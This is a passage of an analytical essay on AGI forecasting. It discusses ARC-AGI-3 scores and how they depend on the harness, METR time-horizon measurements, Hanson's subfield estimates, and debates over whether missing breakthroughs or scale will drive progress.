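The first two scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores depend heavily on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines this as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests.

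In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained about the benchmark's official harness. In its own runs, the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between steps and summarized older material. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

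In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At "high" reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The model was the same in both runs, so the 45-point difference came from the software, mostly from what it allowed the model to remember. Cremer and Whittlestone had picked flexible memory as an ability that would unlock several others. Something like that happened on these games, although engineers supplied the memory by changing how they stored the model's reasoning.

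The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing GPT-6 Astra with rival models, and the 99.9% figure is a better guide to what it can do with good software. Neither measures AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organizers emphasized that closed, predictable puzzle worlds do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

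### Learning and memory

On average, GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. This reverses the result of Lake and colleagues' comparison between DeepMind's Atari program and a professional gamer. But the Atari program started with no knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of data. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so the newer comparison is in some ways fairer. It shows that a trained model can learn a new game quickly, but not that training a model now takes as little data as a child needs to learn.

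Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in effect made the same distinction in December 2025, when he named data efficiency and continual learning as two limitations that still seemed especially plausible to him. He thought there had been some progress on both, but would not have been very surprised if that progress covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level.

The Provider Adapter helps a model remember what happened earlier in a game, but it does not solve continual learning, because the model's parameters stay the same and it does not become a better player for the next user. Kokotajlo suggested that developers might make up for the missing ability with huge collections of files that a model can consult, regular updates to its parameters, and lessons gathered from every copy in use. If that works well enough, AGI may not require continual learning, in which case the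 lists should not have included it as a separate breakthrough.

The games also provide evidence about causal models. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. The system produced these symbols itself, which supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful but not his expectation that engineers would have to build them in. The result covers only worlds where the same action always has the same effect. Working out why a patient is ill or why sales fell is harder, because many causes act at once and the evidence is incomplete.

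### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

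Sixteen hours is two working days. Russell's levels of planning went up to a whole career, so the measured tasks reach only partway up his scale. A long task may also require little planning if it consists of many similar short steps.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. These results suggest that models have become good at carrying out a plan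 within a defined task but are much worse at deciding what is worth doing, which is nearer the top of Russell's hierarchy.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the horizon's rapid early growth after GPT-4 came from passing through this easier range.

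*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

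The largest doubt is whether METR's chart reflects ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that AI completed far shorter tasks in real research than the chart suggests. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart had predicted. Staff at these companies may give AI different tasks from the ones METR chose. The data also come from the companies' own records, though OpenAI has little reason to make its models look worse than they are.

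### Hanson's subfields a decade later

Hanson's method made more specific predictions than the lists, because each expert's answer implies how far a subfield should have come by any later date. The next table projects three of those answers to the end of 2026, assuming a constant pace.

| Expert | Subfield | Answer | Implied total by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% in 20 years (2012) | 8.5% |
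| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% in 20 years (2013) | 33% |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% in 20 years (2014) | Under 1.6% |

Mitchell worked on Copycat, a program that solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" About ten years after Hanson's first interviews, a forum commenter gave a language model ten randomly chosen problems of this kind, and it missed only one. Lewis and Mitchell then made the test harder by changing the order of the alphabet (*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). People still did well, but the accuracy of OpenAI's models fell sharply. The models had apparently relied partly on having seen the alphabet in its usual order many times.

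The ARC-AGI results are better evidence because the puzzles are new to the models and the models are much more recent. These results make the 8.5% figure very hard to defend for abstract puzzles. Mitchell may have meant something broader in 2012, such as noticing that a problem at work resembles one from a different field, and no comparable score exists for that.

Cardie's subfield has also come much further than a third of the way. The same forum commenter thought it was becoming difficult to name any language task on which models did worse than people. METR found one in November 2026, when models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task is demanding, and few people in 1993 would have counted it as language processing. Under Hanson's rule about old definitions, Cardie's field is probably at or near human level.

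Robotic grasping is the hardest of the three to judge. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reported that the robotics company's robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. That would have seemed remarkable in 2014, and it is close to the coffee test. But the company ran the trials itself, and a robot that can put a plate in a sink may still be much clumsier than a person with a key or a shoelace. Nobody has a scale for deciding whether this is 2%, 20% or 50% of human ability, which is why Dollar's answer was hard to interpret when he gave it and can't be checked now.

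The assumption of a constant pace failed badly for the other two, though the experts may still have been right about how far their fields had come. If Cardie was right about the 20% and her field reached human level by 2026, the pace must have doubled about every six years. In Mitchell's case, it would have had to double slightly more often than every three and a half years. There were warning signs at the time. AI Impacts counted 44% of Hanson's respondents who answered the question about pace as seeing acceleration, and most people in the larger 2016 survey had seen it too. Hanson's method also requires a "similar regime", which the field left soon after he collected most of his answers.

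### What a passed test proves

As with Frostbite, a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, yet TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that it stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. The model scored 53 on an index of coding agents, the same as GPT-6 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thought it was more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. User complaints are weak evidence, since satisfied users complain less, but the unchanged coding score lends them some support.

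A test can also understate a model's ability, as the official harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 7.8% with that harness, but a change of software could triple its scores. Anyone who took the 7.8% as a measure of the missing breakthrough would have overestimated how much was missing.

Observers also disagree about whether abilities arrived through new ideas or through scale. Those who believe in missing breakthroughs can cite the first ARC-AGI test. From 2020 to 2024, developers made language models much larger and more expensive, and the score rose by five percentage points. It then jumped by about 70 points with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored only about 12 points higher, a gain of 1.6 points per doubling. On this reading, progress had nearly stalled despite greater scale until someone found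 the missing idea, as McCarthy would have predicted.

Kokotajlo took the opposite view, describing the previous ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". Critics had said that networks needed built-in physics, grammar or symbols, but developers succeeded without adding any of them. Even o3 combined two old ideas, large language models and reinforcement learning. The combination worked because the language model had become good enough to learn from its own attempts. If that is why it worked, the idea was available all along but needed more scale to work, as deep learning once did.

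The two accounts agree on the facts but differ over what to call a breakthrough. Experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues could narrow the disagreement, although they would be very expensive at the scale that matters.

Hybrid systems have not settled the question either. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with a neural network, it scored 31.53% on a contest's puzzles, higher than either scored alone. Marcus's proposal therefore works on a small budget, but models with large budgets and no such program have scored over 90%.

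A forecast depends heavily on which of these accounts the forecaster accepts. Someone who counts the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 as breakthroughs might infer a rate of one every seven years. At that rate, if three more are needed, perhaps for continual learning, judgment and robotics, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the wait are about 8, 19 and 37 years. Someone who thinks scale will be enough would count no missing breakthroughs. A rate based on a single gap between two events could also easily be several times too high or too low.

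### Missing breakthroughs in current forecasts

Some prominent researchers still hold McCarthy's premise. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in a September 2026 interview with Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He could be right and AGI could still come soon, if someone finds a better path quickly.

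Other experts now forecast much earlier dates than the old flat forecasts did, but keep a long tail of later ones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. Davidson's model and the insight model had both put the chance by 2050 at about 10%. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

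The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time horizons and has no component for missing breakthroughs, so forecasters account for them by adjusting its results. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding at an AI company, and a 90th percentile of 2062. In his own forecast, he moved the median about a year and a half later and the 90th percentile 23 years later, mainly to allow for a possible shortage of data and unknown flaws in the model. A breakthrough that nobody knows is missing would be one such flaw.

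Kokotajlo asked whether forecasters should go further and model new paradigms as a fixed chance each year that the trend changes slope, which is the constant hazard rate of the breakthrough models. He left the question open, but gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. A simple mixture shows how such a figure could arise. Suppose there is an 80% chance that existing methods reach AGI well before 2050, and a 20% chance that AGI needs one more breakthrough, of a kind that comes once every 20 years on average. The chance of no AGI by 2050 is then also about 6%. If AGI needs two such breakthroughs instead of one, the chance rises to about 13%. The breakthrough model has a minority of the weight in this mixture, so it adds a tail to the forecast without determining the median.

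If a necessary breakthrough is missing, progress should eventually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for such a slowdown at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research. It saw no evidence that a lack of algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the assessment, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

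In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation from this report puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. Hanson's extrapolation erred by holding the pace constant for centuries, whereas this one assumes that the recent acceleration will continue and that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to the judgment that models lacked in METR's November tests. If that judgment requires an idea nobody has had yet, faster progress on everything else won't help us predict when that idea will come.
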